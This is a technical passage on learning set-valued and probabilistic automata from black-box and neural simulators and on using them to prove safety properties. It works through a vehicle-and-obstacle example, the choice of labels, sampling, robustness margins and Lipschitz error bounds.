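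An ordinary learner for such machines needs a separate state for each number of connected clients. With one client connected, the possible answers are *ack* and *closed all*, and with two they are *ack* and *closed*. The user can remove this distinction by putting *closed* and *closed all* in the same class. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It repeats each query and stores the set of outputs in a table.
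2. It makes a second table in which each output is replaced by its class. Two prefixes lead to the same state if their rows agree in this second table.
3. If two rows agree in the second table but not in the first, it adds prefixes for the outputs that differ. This keeps the merged state from losing transitions.
4. It builds a machine with the states from the second table and the original outputs from the first.
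5. It tests whether the system can produce an output sequence that the machine doesn't allow. If so, it adds the missing transition or a suffix that separates two states, and repeats the process.

The result has two states, one for no connections and one for at least one connection. It also allows runs that can't happen. If one client connects and receives *ack*, the next answer can't be *closed*, because ending the only connection gives *closed all*. But the merged state allows all three answers. These extra runs may cause false alarms, but they can't cause a violation to be missed.

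Pferscher and Aichernig tested the algorithm on five message brokers, programs that pass messages between devices using the MQTT protocol. Five clients could connect, disconnect, subscribe to a topic, unsubscribe and publish. The algorithm learned the same three-state machine for all five brokers. Learning took between 13,975 and 18,375 queries and about 4 to 11 hours. In the first state, no client is connected; in the second, some are connected but none has subscribed; in the third, at least one has subscribed.

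For comparison, Pferscher gave each client its own symbols and used LearnLib to learn a deterministic machine. This worked for only one broker, because the others still gave conflicting responses. Learning took 151,900 queries and 58 hours. The machine had 243 (3⁵) states, presumably because each of the five clients can be disconnected, connected or subscribed.

The user still has to choose the classes, and Pferscher leaves automating this to future work. None of these experiments involved a neural system. For a neural simulator, the classes would have to separate any outputs whose difference matters to the safety property.

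### How many repetitions it takes

Learners of this kind assume that they will see every possible output if they repeat a query often enough. Pferscher calls this the all-weather condition. If an outcome has probability p and the repetitions are independent, the number needed to see it at least once with 95% probability is

n = ⌈ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)⌉

which is roughly 3/p for rare outcomes, or exactly 299 when p is 0.01. The table gives some examples for the vehicle when the mapper draws each action uniformly from its cell:

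| Inputs | Outcome | Probability | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | near at the second step | 22% | 12 |
| fast, fast, fast, fast | far, far, near, hit | 4.0% | 74 |
| fast, fast, fast | still far at the end | 0.62% | 484 |
| fast, fast, fast, slow | hit at the last step | 0.051% | 5,823 |

These numbers are for a single outcome. If a query has 100 outcomes, each with probability 0.01, repeating it 757 times is enough to see all of them with 95% probability. States that are hard to reach require more runs. Three *fast* steps leave the vehicle *far* in only one of 162 runs, so visiting that state ten times takes about 1,620 runs.

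The basic number of repetitions in the broker experiments was ten. If an outcome depends on the mapper choosing one particular client out of five, ten independent draws miss it about 11% of the time, though the learner repeats uncertain queries later. Ten draws would miss an outcome with probability 0.01 90% of the time.

Missed outputs can also produce the wrong number of states, because the learner may wrongly treat two rows as equal or different. Pferscher describes an improved version of the algorithm that shrinks the table during learning and shares repetitions between queries that begin the same way. With 30 repetitions per query, the original version correctly learned one of 50 randomly generated machines, and the improved one learned all 50. Each machine had 15 states, five inputs and five outputs.

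The W-method, a classical way to test deterministic machines, produces a finite set of sequences that exposes every system that behaves differently from the hypothesis and has at most k more states. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to nondeterministic automata. This tells a tester which sequences to try, but the tester still has to repeat each one, because a single run on a black box shows only one of the sequence's possible outcomes.

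### When a set-valued machine supports a safety proof

A set-valued machine is an over-approximation only if the learner missed no outcome. The last row of the repetition table gives an example of a missed outcome. Actions of 3, 3, 3 and 1.5 move the vehicle 10.5 m, so *fast, fast, fast, slow* can end in a collision. A learner that repeated the sequence 299 times would miss the collision about 86% of the time. The resulting machine could then appear to prove that one slow step among the first four always prevents a collision during those steps.

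Random draws alone can't rule out such errors. If the vehicle started 3 m from the obstacle, only a *fast* action of exactly 3 would cause an immediate collision, and a uniform draw has essentially no chance of choosing it. The mapper should also try the ends of each cell, which reveal both collisions at once. For a trained network, the dangerous action may lie in the middle of the cell, so testing the ends doesn't replace a proof that no outcome is missing.

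A simulator that samples from a Gaussian distribution gives every interval some probability, however small. If the output labels are intervals of a single sampled number, every label is possible at every step, and the exact set-valued machine allows everything. Probabilities describe such a simulator better than sets of possible labels. A learner with limited repetitions would return a machine that allows fewer labels and looks more useful, but only because the rare outcomes did not occur in its samples.

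### How state merging compares probabilities

A learner estimates probabilities by counting how often each output occurs. The Python library AALpy, which von Berg and Aichernig extended, stores these counts in a common internal format. Ignoring the counts gives a set-valued machine, while dividing each count by the total for its state and input gives a probabilistic one.

The learner also has to decide when two histories lead to the same state. IOALERGIA, the algorithm used in CASTLE, uses a statistical test for this. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) sets three conditions for merging two histories. The histories must end in the same label, the frequencies of their next outputs must be close for every input, and the same must hold for every pair of matching continuations.

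Hoeffding's inequality determines what counts as close. Suppose the learner sent an input n₁ times after one history and n₂ times after the other, and a certain output followed f₁ and f₂ times. The histories pass the test if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where ε controls how strict the test is. With little data, the right-hand side is large, so histories count as alike unless there is clear evidence against it.

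For example, a sample might contain 100 runs of *slow, fast* and 100 of *fast, fast*, all ending after the second step. The first sequence can't end in *near*, because it moves the vehicle at most 4.5 m. If the second ends in *near* 22 times and ε = 0.05, the difference of 0.22 is below the limit of 0.27, so the test treats the histories *slow* and *fast* as alike. After merging them, the model gives *near* a probability of 11% after both sequences, although the correct values are 0% and about 22%. In a set-valued machine, the same merge would only add a possible *near* after *slow, fast*, so it wouldn't hide any danger. Longer runs would make the difference easier to detect.

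*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a χ² test instead, which separates states better but produces slightly larger machines. On the 200 runs above, the χ² statistic would be 24.7, far above the usual 5% limit of 3.84, so the test would keep the histories apart.

Hudák and colleagues' method, Lexpop, trains a recurrent neural network to choose actions and then learns a stochastic Mealy machine from its recorded decisions. The machine's inputs are observations and its outputs are actions. The set of observations is already finite, so the method doesn't need a mapper for real numbers. On seven single-environment problems, the machines learned by state merging had between 4 and 20 states on average. In one drone problem, the network reached its goal with an estimated probability of 0.61 and the extracted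 machine with 0.58, compared with 0.40 for a conventional solver. The machine's figure is exact because they could check it against a known model of the environment. They also note that automata learning typically has difficulty with large sets of actions and observations, and offer a second extraction method based on a neural network.

Active learners can also learn probabilities. In *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) put a probability distribution in each entry of the L\* table. In their example, a faulty coffee machine gives coffee with probability 0.8 after a coin and a button press, and otherwise resets. A practical version estimates the distributions by sampling. In their experiments, it was more accurate than IOALERGIA with about the same amount of data.

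### Why another controller can change the probabilities

Like the frequencies in logged runs, learned probabilities depend on who chooses the concrete actions, and more data doesn't change that. If the vehicle is x metres from the obstacle and the mapper draws u from a distribution μ over the cell, then

P(label o) = μ({u in the cell : x − u has label o})

Earlier draws matter too, because they determine how likely each distance x is after a given sequence of labels.

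With uniform draws, *fast, fast, fast, slow* ends in a collision in about one of 1,944 runs. If a controller instead chooses uniformly from the upper half of each cell (above 2.25 m for *fast* and above 0.75 m for *slow*), the collision probability rises sixteenfold, to 0.82%. A controller that always sends the largest action in the cell collides every time, while one whose *fast* steps never exceed 2 m never collides during this sequence.

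The change can be bounded if the new controller chooses inputs much as the mapper did. Suppose that, whatever happened before, the controller is never more than c times as likely as the mapper to choose an input from any given part of a cell. Then the probability of an outcome over n steps can rise by a factor of at most cⁿ. In the example, c is 2 and n is 4, which gives exactly the factor of 16. The bound grows quickly with n, and there is no such bound for a controller that always sends the same real number.

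The convergence results for IOALERGIA don't solve this problem. Mao and colleagues assume that the recorded runs would use every input infinitely often if they continued forever, but this condition applies only to symbols, not to the concrete actions behind them. CASTLE has discrete actions, but its clusters create a similar dependence because different policies may visit different parts of the same cluster. Collecting new runs with each improved policy, as Tappler and colleagues do, therefore helps.

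An engineer who wants the collision probability for a particular controller should let that controller choose the concrete actions, or at least draw them from recordings of its actions in similar situations. If the controller changes later, the engineer has to estimate the probabilities again. But a complete set-valued machine remains valid as long as the new controller's actions stay within the same cells.

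## Which safety properties the learned automaton can express

Even a complete and accurate machine describes the vehicle only as *far*, *near* or *hit*. These labels cannot express the requirement that the vehicle stay at least 0.5 m from the obstacle, because *near* covers both 0.4 m and 4 m.

### When the labels are enough

Let a run be a sequence of concrete actions and observations, and let a property be the set of runs that satisfy it. Write abs(r) for the sequence of input symbols and output labels that the mapper assigns to the run r. The alphabets can express a property P exactly if there is a set Q of abstract sequences such that, for every run r,

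**r is in P if and only if abs(r) is in Q**

Such a set exists exactly when any two runs with the same symbols and labels get the same verdict. The proof has two directions:

- Suppose Q exists, and the runs r and s have the same symbols and labels. Then abs(r) and abs(s) are the same sequence, so either both are in Q or neither is. The same is therefore true of r and s in P.
- Suppose runs with the same symbols and labels always get the same verdict. Let Q contain abs(r) for every r in P. If s is in P, then abs(s) is in Q by definition. If abs(s) is in Q, then some run r in P has the same symbols and labels as s, so s is in P too.

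The criterion covers every conceivable run, because an engineer doesn't know in advance which runs a black box can produce. For the gap of 0.5 m, though, two runs that the vehicle really can produce are enough to break it. All the actions below are *fast*:

| Actions | Distances | Labels | Gap kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25, four times | 7.75, 5.5, 3.25, 1 | far, far, near, near | yes |
| 2.4, four times | 7.6, 5.2, 2.8, 0.4 | far, far, near, near | no |

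Many safety properties have the form "always stay in S", where S is a set of observations. If the mapper is stateless, the labels can express such a property exactly when S is a union of cells. When S is a union of cells, a run stays in S exactly when all its labels belong to those cells. If S is not a union of cells, some cell contains one observation inside S and another outside it. Two one-step runs with the same action, one ending at each of these observations, have the same label, but only one run satisfies the property.

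*An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) calls a partition "proposition preserving" if all states in a cell agree on every basic condition in the specification. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) and *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024), which build finite models of continuous systems, assume this property by taking the goal and unsafe regions to be unions of cells. The 2024 paper says this assumption loses no generality. That is reasonable if the engineer can draw the cells freely, but not if they come from a clustering algorithm or a trained encoder, or if the permitted cells can't match the shape of a goal or unsafe region.

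### A stricter property and a weaker one

When S is not a union of cells, two substitutes are available. Let S⁻ be the union of all cells that lie entirely inside S, and S⁺ the union of all cells that contain at least one point of S. Then S⁻ is contained in S, and S in S⁺, so for every run

**always in S⁻ ⟹ always in S ⟹ always in S⁺**

Proving the stricter property therefore proves the original, and anything that violates the weaker property also violates the original.

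For the gap, S contains all distances of at least 0.5 m. Only *far* lies entirely inside S, so the stricter property is "always *far*". Both *far* and *near* contain points of S, so the weaker property is "never *hit*". Four actions of 2.5 m end in a hit, which violates the weaker property and so shows that the vehicle doesn't always keep the gap.

Neither substitute shows whether the second run in the table keeps the gap, because that run violates the stricter property but not the weaker one. The substitutes also can't prove that the vehicle always keeps the gap during its first three steps, which is true because three actions move it at most 9 m. The stricter property proves this only for the first step, because two actions of 3 m are enough to make the label *near*. A machine that excludes a hit in the first three steps doesn't prove it either, because a vehicle that hasn't hit the obstacle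 may be 0.4 m away.

Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to longer formulas in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They say that a condition *must* hold in a cell if every point of the cell satisfies it, and *may* hold if at least one point does. They first rewrite the formula so that "not" appears only directly before basic conditions. They then replace each condition p with "p must hold" and each "not p" with "not (p may hold)", and leave "always", "eventually" and "until" unchanged. If the finite model satisfies the new formula, the continuous system satisfies the original one, but a violation of the new formula does not show that the continuous system violates the original.

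The rule widens the condition of an if-then requirement and narrows its conclusion. For example, suppose the requirement is "if the gap is below 2 m, the next gap is still at least 0.5 m". The gap may be below 2 m in *near* and *hit*, and it is guaranteed to be at least 0.5 m only in *far*, so the translation is "if the label is *near* or *hit*, the next label is *far*". Someone who narrowed both parts could prove a formula that doesn't cover the dangerous cases. Peper and colleagues count careless translation among four typical errors in building such models.

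### Adding the missing label

It is better to split *near* at 0.5 m, so that *near* covers distances from 0.5 m to 5 m and *too close* covers distances above 0 but below 0.5 m. The set S is then the union of *far* and *near*, and the requirement becomes "never *too close* or *hit*". A complete set-valued machine with these four labels is enough to prove that the vehicle keeps the gap for its first three steps, and to show that four *fast* steps may end *too close*.

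The new label makes the requirement expressible, but the learner may never receive it. If *slow* always sends 1 and *fast* always sends 2, every distance is a whole number, so the label *too close* never appears. The learner then finds the same ten-state machine as before, in which the vehicle goes straight from *near* to *hit*. If the representative of *fast* were changed to 2.4, the new label would appear after four steps.

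### What different requirements need

*On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli, 2026) combines two earlier catalogues of requirements, one from the car industry and one from aerospace, into ten classes. The table uses the paper's aircraft examples. Its last two columns apply the criterion above to each example, assuming that the mapper receives only the current values of the relevant signals.

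| Requirement | Aircraft example | What the labels must show | Mapper memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a value | The altitude sent to the autopilot is at least 1,000 m above ground | Which side of the limit | None |
| Relation between signals | Fuel consumption is quadratic in speed | Whether the relation holds, within a tolerance | None |
| Response deadline | The autopilot takes full control within 10 s of activation | Activation and full control | None |
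| Spike | No spike above 100 V reaches an actuator | Whether a sudden, brief jump occurred | Recent values |
| Response to a new target | After a change from 8,000 m to 10,000 m, the altitude never exceeds 10,020 m | Position relative to the target | The old and new targets |
| Oscillation | No yaw oscillation with a period below 3 s lasts more than 10 s | Whether such an oscillation is present | A window of past values |

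Limits on a single signal are the easiest case. With n thresholds, n + 1 intervals are enough, as in Waga's ten speed intervals for nine limits, provided that each threshold value always belongs to the same side. If one requirement uses "above 5 m" and another uses "at least 5 m", the value 5 needs its own label. With several signals, the numbers of intervals multiply, so three thresholds on the distance and two on the speed give 4 × 3 = 12 combinations.

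### Relations between signals

A car's time to collision is its gap x divided by its closing speed v. In the running example, v is measured in metres per step, so a time to collision of at least two steps means x ≥ 2v. The boundary x = 2v is a slanted line in the plane of gap and speed.

As with the tipping limit of the two-wheeled robot, no finite grid of boxes can exactly separate the two sides of such a line. The line has infinitely many points, so some box contains two of them, say (x₁, v₁) and (x₂, v₂) with x₁ < x₂ and v₁ < v₂. That box also contains (x₁, v₂) and (x₂, v₁). The first violates the requirement because the gap x₁ is smaller than 2v₂, while the second satisfies it. The box therefore gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same label.

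Finer boxes reduce the undecided share but require many more labels. If each box covers 1 m of gap and 0.5 m per step of speed, 60 boxes cover gaps from 0 to 10 m and speeds from 0 to 3 m per step. The line crosses six of them, leaving 10% undecided. Halving both widths gives 240 boxes, of which the line crosses twelve, so the undecided share falls to 5% while the number of labels quadruples.

Rectangular grid cells can't exactly match the regions used by Peper and colleagues either, because those regions are circles. Their simulated vehicle moves in an area of 50 by 40 units, must stay more than 5 units from an obstacle, and must get within 8 units of a goal. With ten columns and ten rows, six cells overlap the forbidden circle and a seventh touches it, so the area to avoid grows from about 79 to 140 square units. Only four cells lie entirely inside the goal circle, so the goal shrinks from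 about 201 to 80 square units. Finer grids let Peper and colleagues verify more of the starting cells that were actually safe, though part of that gain came from more accurate transitions.

Labelling the relation itself avoids the grid. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) describes partitions whose cells depend on the signs of chosen polynomials. For the time to collision, the polynomial is x − 2v, and two labels are enough, one for values of at least 0 and one for negative values. The mapper can calculate the label directly if the observation includes both the gap and the speed, as it could for the adaptive cruise control. The vehicle's observation contains only the distance, so its mapper also has to store the last action or the previous distance.

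### Rates of change and other memory

The requirement "the distance never drops by more than 2 m in one step" also involves two distances. Suppose the labels are intervals one metre wide, and the label changes from 7–8 m to 5–6 m in one step. The distance may have dropped by anything between 1 and 3 m, so the labels don't show whether the drop exceeded the limit. The mapper has to store the previous distance, as it did for the label *closing fast*.

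However, a mapper needs memory only when a requirement depends on earlier concrete values that the labels have discarded. A requirement can refer to any number of earlier labels without such memory, because a model checker follows the whole sequence. For example, Waga tested a limit on acceleration: whenever the speed is below 30, it must stay below 80 for the next eight time units. Another requirement is that after a gear change, the car must stay in the new gear for up to three time units. The formulas include these time limits, so the stateless mapper is sufficient.

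The altitude change in the table can need fixed or moving thresholds, depending on the target. If the target is always 10,000 m, fixed thresholds at 9,990, 10,010 and 10,020 m show whether the aircraft overshoots and whether it settles within 10 m of the target. If the pilot can choose any target, the thresholds move with it, so the mapper has to compare each altitude with the current target.

Detecting oscillations requires even more memory. Mandrioli and colleagues explain that describing an oscillation by its values over time requires constraining the signal at many moments and assuming a particular shape. They propose a language that instead refers to the strength of different frequencies in the signal. A mapper could apply this idea by storing a window of recent observations, calculating how strong each frequency is, and returning a label such as *oscillating*.

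In principle, one extra label can make any safety property expressible if a program can monitor it. The mapper runs the monitor and returns *violated* as soon as no continuation could satisfy the property. But the learner must then learn the monitor's memory too, which can make the automaton much larger or even infinite. The label also covers only that property, so a new requirement means learning the automaton again.

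### Properties that refer to actions

A Mealy machine's transitions carry input symbols and output labels, so a property can refer to both. The criterion applies to inputs in the same way. For example, the claim "if no action exceeds 2 m, the vehicle doesn't hit the obstacle in its first four steps" is true, since the vehicle then moves at most 8 m. But *fast* includes actions on both sides of 2 m, so an action with either symbol may satisfy the condition. The stricter translation therefore drops the condition and requires that no four actions cause a hit, and this requirement is false.

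A separate symbol *medium* for actions above 1.5 and up to 2 solves this. The engineer can then check all sequences that contain only *slow* and *medium*.

Some properties depend on what an earlier exchange achieved, such as a successful login. *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani, 2025) adds this information to a machine after learning it, using a small table of which input-output pairs make a proposition true or false. In its example of a protected file, AUTH becomes true when the input CRED (credentials) gets the output OK, and false when it gets ERR. One can then check that reading the file succeeds only while AUTH is true. This requires no new labels and no memory in the mapper, because the existing symbols and labels already determine when AUTH changes. The method can't recover a distinction that is missing from the labels, so it wouldn't help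 with the gap of 0.5 m.

### Probabilities

No single run can satisfy or violate the claim "the probability of coming too close within four steps is below 10%", so the claim isn't a set of runs. The labels have to express the event inside it, coming too close within four steps, which is a set of runs. The model also needs probabilities instead of sets of possible outputs.

If the labels can't express the event, the two substitutes give bounds on its probability. Suppose the mapper draws four *fast* actions uniformly from their cell. The vehicle then hits the obstacle in about 13% of runs and stops being *far* in every run. With the original three labels, we can therefore only bound the probability of breaking the 0.5 m limit between about 13% and 100%. With the label *too close*, an accurate model gives the correct value of about 29%.

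### Deadlines and events between samples

Engineers usually state deadlines in seconds, which have to be converted to steps for a learned automaton. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies this conversion for signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. Its version of STL checks the signal only at regular ticks, so it divides each time limit by the length of a tick and rounds down.

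The main example is a heart model, in which activity in the lower chambers must follow activity in the upper chambers after 180 to 240 milliseconds. With 1 ms ticks, this delay is 180 to 240 ticks, and with the 20 ms steps of the ANYmal D network it would be 9 to 12 steps. If each input symbol lasted half a second, both limits would round down to 0, and the two events would have to happen in the same step. An alphabet therefore can't express short deadlines if its symbols last too long.

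Roop and colleagues proved that the original requirement and its sampled version agree if the signal doesn't change between ticks. They then verified the heart requirement with a model checker in 66 seconds. They rounded all signal values to three decimal places for this check, so the result is exact only for the rounded signal.

Real signals change between ticks. Roop and colleagues suggest sampling at least twice as fast as the signal's highest frequency (the Nyquist criterion) so that no relevant change goes unnoticed. But sampling at this rate can still miss threshold crossings. For example, if a sine wave between −1 and 1 is sampled four times per cycle, halfway between its peaks and zeros, every sample is about 0.71 or −0.71, although the wave exceeds 0.9 once in every cycle. The samples are enough to reconstruct the wave, but a label that compares each sample with 0.9 never shows a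 violation.

Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, give a condition that does rule out missed events. Each combination of true and false conditions has to last at least one sampling period, so that at least one sample falls within it. Even then, the exact time of a change remains uncertain by up to one period. When one translates a result about samples back to continuous time, the time limits therefore have to become looser:

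| Result for samples one second apart | What follows in continuous time |
|---|---|
| The event happens between 2 and 5 seconds from now | It happens between 1 and 6 seconds from now |
| The condition holds from 2 to 5 seconds from now | It holds from 3 to 4 seconds from now |

Furia and Rossi prove this for formulas that don't place one temporal operator inside another.

Another approach is to require a safety margin at each sample. Fainekos and Pappas's *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* shows that if a signal's dynamics meet certain conditions and its samples satisfy a timed requirement by a large enough margin, the continuous signal satisfies it too. For example, suppose the gap between two cars changes by at most 20 m per second and the system measures it every 0.1 seconds. Every moment between two measurements is within 0.05 seconds of one of them, so the gap can differ from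 that measurement by at most 1 m. If every measured gap is at least 1.5 m, the cars always stay at least 0.5 m apart. To guarantee that 0.5 m gap, the threshold in the output alphabet should be at 1.5 m.

A neural simulator returns nothing between its steps, so finer labels can't reveal what happens there. The ANYmal D network could miss a 5 ms foot impact, and the learner would then not detect it. In the running example, this isn't a problem if the vehicle never reverses during a step, because the gap is then always smallest at the end of the step.

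### Clusters that cross the safety limit

In the earlier example, k-means divided the vehicle's distances at 3.5 and 6.5 m, so the lowest cluster contains both safe and unsafe distances. For the 0.5 m gap, the stricter property is "always above 3.5 m". The weaker property allows all three clusters, so even a run that ends in a collision satisfies it.

Adding a safety flag to each cluster number makes the partition follow the boundary of S. Observations in cluster C get the label "C, safe" if they are inside S and "C, unsafe" if they are outside. Every new cell then lies entirely inside or outside S, so S is a union of cells. This at most doubles the number of labels, and often adds far fewer, because most clusters lie on one side of the boundary. In the vehicle example, only the lowest cluster needs to be split, so four labels are enough. With m safety limits, k clusters produce at most k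 · 2ᵐ labels.

The labels *goal* and *bad* in CASTLE work similarly, and Tappler and colleagues mention that people who know the system could add further labels for potentially dangerous situations. The mapper should calculate such labels from the original observation, because the reduced observation may no longer contain the quantity that defines danger.

A tool that later merges similar clusters to use fewer labels should merge only those with the same flags, because merging clusters with different flags can erase the distinction between them.

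### More input symbols don't add output labels

Splitting input symbols can remove apparent nondeterminism, but it does not change the output labels. Even with a hundred different symbols for the vehicle's actions, the label *near* would still cover both 0.4 m and 4 m.

With very fine input symbols, one could calculate the distance by adding up the actions. If the only actions are 1 and 2, the sequence of symbols determines the distance exactly. But this calculation uses the equation x′ = x − u, which the learner was supposed to make unnecessary and which one can't assume for a black box.

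Finer output labels can increase apparent nondeterminism. For example, every *fast* action from 3.2 m gave *near* before that label was split at 0.5 m. After the split, some give *near* and others give *too close*. The engineer should therefore choose the output labels from the requirements before deciding how to deal with conflicting answers.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Two runs of four *fast* actions can get the same labels, *far, far, near, near*, and both keep the required 0.5 m gap, but by very different margins. The actions 1.6, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.9 leave the vehicle 3 m from the obstacle, a margin of 2.5 m. Four actions of 2.35 leave it 0.6 m away, a margin of 0.1 m.

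In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas proposed replacing the verdicts true and false with a range of values to preserve such differences. In the version that Waga uses, the margin of "y is above c" is y − c. The margin of an "or" is the larger of its two margins, and the margin of an "always" is the smallest margin over time. A run satisfies the requirement if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

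An unfinished run has a range of possible margins because its later steps are unknown. After four actions of 2.35, the margin for always keeping the gap can be at most 0.1 m, but later steps may make it negative. After four actions of 2.4, the margin can be at most −0.1 m, so every continuation violates the requirement and the run is a bad prefix.

The size of the margin matters because observations contain errors. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that, if the basic conditions depend smoothly enough on the signal, the margin changes at most in proportion to the largest change in the signal. For the gap, the margin changes by no more than that largest change. So if each measured distance is off by up to 0.3 m, the run with a margin of 2.5 m still satisfies the requirement, but the run with a margin of 0.1 m may not.

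Margins also help to find violations. A true-or-false label doesn't show whether one safe run came closer to danger than another. FalCAuN therefore calculates margins from the simulator's real-valued outputs, even though its learner receives only labels. In one version, it makes 60 random changes to each input sequence, keeps the five results with the smallest margins, and repeats the process from those five. For the same reason, an engineer learning an automaton from a neural simulator should store the raw observations.

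Extra thresholds can add some of this information to the automaton. If a threshold at 1 m splits *near* so that distances from 0.5 to 1 m have their own label, the lowest label in a run shows whether the margin was below 0.5 m. Each further threshold narrows the range but adds another label and possibly more states.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes this margin in value from a margin in time, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without changing the verdict. The automaton preserves more of the margin in time than of the margin in value, because it counts steps. If the vehicle must be *near* within six steps and gets there after four, the sequence of labels shows that it had two steps to spare.

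## What a proof about the automaton says about the neural system

Suppose the machine with the representatives 1 and 3 also has the label *too close*, for distances above 0 but below 0.5 m. With these representatives the vehicle stops only at whole metres, so a model checker can prove that *too close* never appears. But four *fast* actions of 2.4 leave the vehicle 0.4 m from the obstacle. The proof is correct for a vehicle that moves 1 m or 3 m at a time, but not for one that can move any distance up to 3 m.

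### Inputs sent and inputs covered

"The property holds" can mean that it holds for the inputs the mapper sends or for every input in the cells. The second claim is stronger, because the cells include the inputs the mapper sends. Confusing the two can be dangerous. In the same machine, nine *slow* steps in a row never cause a hit, because the mapper's input for *slow* moves the vehicle only 9 m in nine steps. A controller that always sends 1.5 also uses only *slow* actions, but it hits the obstacle on the seventh step.

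Violations are easier to interpret. If a sequence of representatives violates the property, one run on the simulator confirms the violation and refutes both claims. When black-box checking finds no violation, the result is that the system satisfies the property, which Waga notes "is not always correct", because the tests may have missed a difference between the automaton and the system. So even the claim about representatives depends on how thorough the tests are.

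The claim about representatives is enough if the controller can send only 1 and 3. Rounding the controller's output to the nearest representative before it reaches the vehicle would ensure this.

Sun and Shoukry (2021) do something similar in *NNSynth*, where the cells contain states instead of actions. They train a neural controller, evaluate it at the centre of each cell, and build a finite model from those actions and a few nearby ones. The final controller applies the same action in every state of a cell, so it never uses an action that is missing from the model. In systems with many dimensions, this was more than 50 or even 100 times faster than existing methods, which search all combinations of states and actions. The network only guides the search, and the guarantee applies to the finite controller that replaces it.

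### Why the containment theorem doesn't close the gap

The containment theorem would extend the verdict to every action in the cells only if the learned machine contained the abstraction. The machine lacks the run *far, far, near, too close*, so it doesn't contain the abstraction, and tests that send only 1 and 3 can't reveal the missing run.

Testing with other actions would reveal the problem but couldn't solve it while the machine stays deterministic. Aarts and colleagues prove that if a deterministic machine contains another machine, the two are equivalent. The vehicle's abstraction can output either *far, far* or *far, near* for the input *fast, fast*, so no deterministic machine can be equivalent to it or, by this result, contain it. Splitting the symbols doesn't help, because every finite alphabet for the vehicle leaves some input sequence with more than one possible output.

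An engineer who wants a result that holds for whole cells can either learn a set-valued machine or keep the deterministic one and calculate how far the system can drift from the deterministic machine's predictions.

### How far two runs can drift apart

Write the system as s′ = f(s, u), where s is the state and u the action. Suppose there are two numbers L and B, called Lipschitz constants, such that for all states and actions

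|f(s, u) − f(t, v)| ≤ L·|s − t| + B·|u − v|

L limits how much one step can enlarge a difference between states, and B how strongly a difference between actions affects the next state.

Now compare two runs from the same starting state. One uses a controller's actions, the other uses their representatives, and each action differs from its representative by at most δ. Let eₖ be the distance between the two states after k steps. At the start e₀ = 0, and each step gives

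eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + Bδ

So e₁ is at most Bδ, e₂ is at most Bδ(1 + L), and in general

**eₖ ≤ Bδ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)**

For the vehicle, L and B are both 1. With the original cells, a *fast* action can be almost 1.5 m from its representative, 3, so the bound after four steps is about 6 m, which is useless. If the mapper instead rounds each action to the nearest tenth of a metre, which takes 31 input symbols, δ is 0.05 and the bound after four steps is 0.2 m.

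The table shows the bound in metres for B = 1, δ = 0.05 and different values of L:

| L | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 5.7 | 64 million |

Fifty steps take one second for the ANYmal D network. If L is below 1, the effect of old differences shrinks over time and the bound never exceeds Bδ/(1 − L). If L is even slightly above 1, the bound eventually grows exponentially.

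### Transferring the verdict with a safety margin

Suppose the vehicle must keep a gap of at least 0.5 m during its first four steps. Since the bound is 0.2 m, the engineer checks the machine with 31 symbols against a threshold of 0.7 m. If a sequence of representatives always leaves at least 0.7 m, every sequence of actions with the same symbols leaves at least 0.5 m.

The margin is necessary even in this simple system:

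| Actions | Final gap |
|---|---|
| 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.4 (representatives) | 0.60 m |
| 2.34, 2.34, 2.44, 2.44 (same symbols) | 0.44 m |

The machine would wrongly accept this sequence of symbols if the threshold were 0.5 m. At 0.7 m, it rejects the sequence but accepts four steps of 2.3, which leave 0.8 m.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the general version of this step, which adapts the specification to the error of the abstraction. The substitute property is stricter than the original and becomes stricter still as the horizon grows, so a margin calculated for four steps doesn't justify any conclusion about the fifth. For ten steps the threshold would have to be at 1 m, or at 6.2 m if L were 1.5, which is more than half the distance to the obstacle.

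A proof doesn't need Lipschitz constants if the system is monotone, meaning that runs that start in a certain order stay in that order. Larger and smaller actions can also keep runs in order. The vehicle is monotone in both respects, because a larger action always leaves a smaller gap. Two runs therefore cover all sequences of three *slow* steps. Three actions of 0 leave 10 m and three actions of 1.5 leave 5.5 m, so every other sequence leaves a gap between these distances and the label is always *far*.

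### Why the bound is weak for neural networks

For a trained network, we first have to find L and B. Testing many pairs of inputs gives only a lower bound, since the network may be steeper somewhere between the samples. A certified upper bound requires the network's weights, so we can no longer treat the simulator as a black box.

Certified bounds can be enormous. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trains language models to keep their Lipschitz constants small. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a certified bound of 10²⁶⁴. The model's real sensitivity may be far lower, but a proof can only use the certified bound. These models were not simulators, though many simulators use the same architecture.

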